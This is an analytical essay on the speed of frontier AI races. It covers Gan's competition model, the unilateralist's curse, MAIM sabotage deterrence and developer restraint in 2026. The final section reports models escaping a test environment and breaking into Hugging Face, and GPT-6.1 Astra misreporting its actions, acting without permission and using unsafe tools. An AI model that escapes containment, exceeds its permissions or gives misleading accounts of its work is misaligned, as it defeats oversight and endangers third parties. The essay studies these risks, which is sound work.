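*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model of how fast companies develop AI, rather than how careful they are. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the computing power they all put into research, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent.

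In Gan's model, a company that moves faster improves its chance at the commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition for that prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. If the total danger at a given speed stays the same as more companies join, each one races harder. If every new company brings its own danger, each may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

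If one company alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only partway. The model also suggests that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it in September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties or limit on speed.

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would choose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could achieve if companies race, but it isn't evidence that they will.

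The two models consider different kinds of openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to hurry. Gan found that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because nobody could then get ahead. Secrecy also makes an agreement harder to check. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In their model, a low risk of disaster leads to endless racing and a high risk rules it out.

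People may also race for reasons that these calculations leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The experimenters concluded that participants' choices depended partly on what their opponent did and on fear of falling behind, not just on how much they liked risk. However, the risk fell only on the player who took it, a simplification also found in an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019). The experiment therefore did not test whether a shared danger restrains people.

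### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers could be dangerous even if none of them wanted to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined several people who care only about the common good. Each can take a step that would affect everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. The step will be taken more often than it should be, because it takes only one person who underestimates the harm.

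Suppose a step in AI development is too dangerous to take, but each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* developers takes the step is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 10 per cent with two developers, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten. To keep the total at 5 per cent with ten developers, each would have to be wrong only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

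The independence assumption probably exaggerates the effect. Developers read the same research and use similar safety tests, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always agreed, the chance would stay at 5 per cent however many there were. The effect also depends on how many developers are able to take the step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns, but few of those programmes could have competed with today's leaders.

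Fear of a catastrophe gives little protection against this kind of error, because a developer that wrongly thinks a step is safe will not fear it. Bostrom and colleagues proposed instead that people in this position should defer to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, notes that they conceded history does not clearly support this principle. Someone who acts without general approval is sometimes right. If each of ten developers could veto a step, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous, they would block about 40 per cent of safe steps. That might still be worthwhile where a mistake could be fatal, since developers could return to a blocked step later.

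### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that states can threaten one another's AI projects. They reasoned that a state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it controlled the system or lost control of it, so they expected rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They thought fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

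Sabotage would begin with spying. Hackers or insiders could then quietly spoil a system's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm was meant to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to make this order of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also wanted states to agree not to fortify data centres, since MAIM works only if the projects stay vulnerable.

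Nuclear deterrence threatens an attacker with a loss much greater than the possible gain, while MAIM mainly threatens to take the gain away. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If sabotage has a probability *p* of stopping it, the project is still worth trying when

100 × (1 − *p*) > 10, or *p* < 90 per cent.

In the earlier nuclear example, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, made a similar objection, arguing that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged.

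In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney raised several other problems. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could keep advancing in steps that each seemed too small to justify a war. It might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and rivals who found it might misjudge how capable the system was. Sabotage could also escalate. The United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that accepting an American lead was safer than attacking.

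Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They proposed fully automated AI research as a threshold, and expected rivals to have months or years to respond after a state crossed it. They also argued that vague thresholds can still deter, as American warnings about cyberattacks on the power grid seem to do. They argued that the race itself creates the risk of escalation, and that states would be tempted to attack one another's projects even without a plan for managing that risk. Sabotage could be useful even if it deterred nobody, they added, because a determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its project and would thereby reveal its intentions.

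This is a better defence of sabotage as a way to delay superintelligence than as a way to deter states from pursuing it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no bomb, and the Soviet Union left even China's small arsenal alone in 1969. Covert sabotage between the United States and China is easier to imagine than missile strikes. In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the probabilities are about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, 60 per cent that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and 60 per cent that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, they give

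0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent.

More competing states could strengthen this kind of restraint, because any of them might sabotage a project it feared. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason to do so than China, since Russia has less hope of keeping up. But the unilateralist's curse applies to sabotage too, because each additional state could also attack over a false alarm.

### What developers did in 2026

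AI developers have recently held back some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

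OpenAI announced a pause in some model work later that month, a few days after its main rival, Anthropic, said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research.

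On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went ahead without permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and expected them to be even more capable. The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

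Meanwhile, AI development has continued at a fast pace. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. In September the leader of Anthropic's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

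Many employees at both companies no longer believe these models can be safely released, according to the people who spoke to Mills. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some fear that executives will put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, according to the company. Mills's sources are anonymous and may not represent most employees, but they know far more about the unreleased models than outsiders do.

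### Why did the companies hold back?

| Act | How fear of a catastrophe could explain it | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some internal work, August | The pause covered activities inside the company as well as products | It reassured staff, lawmakers and future investors |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model was deceptive and exceeded its instructions | Few customers would want such a model |
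| Six companies sign the White House Accord, September | It commits them to safety controls and audits | It costs them little speed and may discourage stricter laws |
| Anthropic delays part of a model's training, reported in November | A model can be dangerous before its release | Better security also protects trade secrets |

Commercial motives could explain the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra almost by themselves. A model that misleads its users and does things they never asked for is a poor product, and any harm it caused could damage OpenAI's reputation or bring lawsuits. Dropping a release also does little to prevent a loss of control that begins inside the company. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

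OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence that its leaders feared a serious accident, because it covered internal work that customers would never have seen. But OpenAI itself gave the news to Axios, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. American lawmakers were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, worried employees can restrain a company even when its executives are less worried, at least while those employees are hard to replace.

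None of the four acts required a company to give up much to its rivals, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if safety meant losing its lead. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, did join calls in September for slower development, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Gan's model suggests that a company that fears both a catastrophe and its rivals would ask everyone to slow down while continuing to compete. Making that request is also an easy way to look responsible. The companies could show that they meant it by supporting a limit on speed that a government could enforce against all of them.

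The events of 2026 can't show directly whether restraint weakens as the number of developers grows, because largely the same few companies led the field throughout. But OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposite decisions about a pause within days of each other, even though both had reported security incidents involving their models. More companies at the frontier would make it more likely that at least one decided not to pause.
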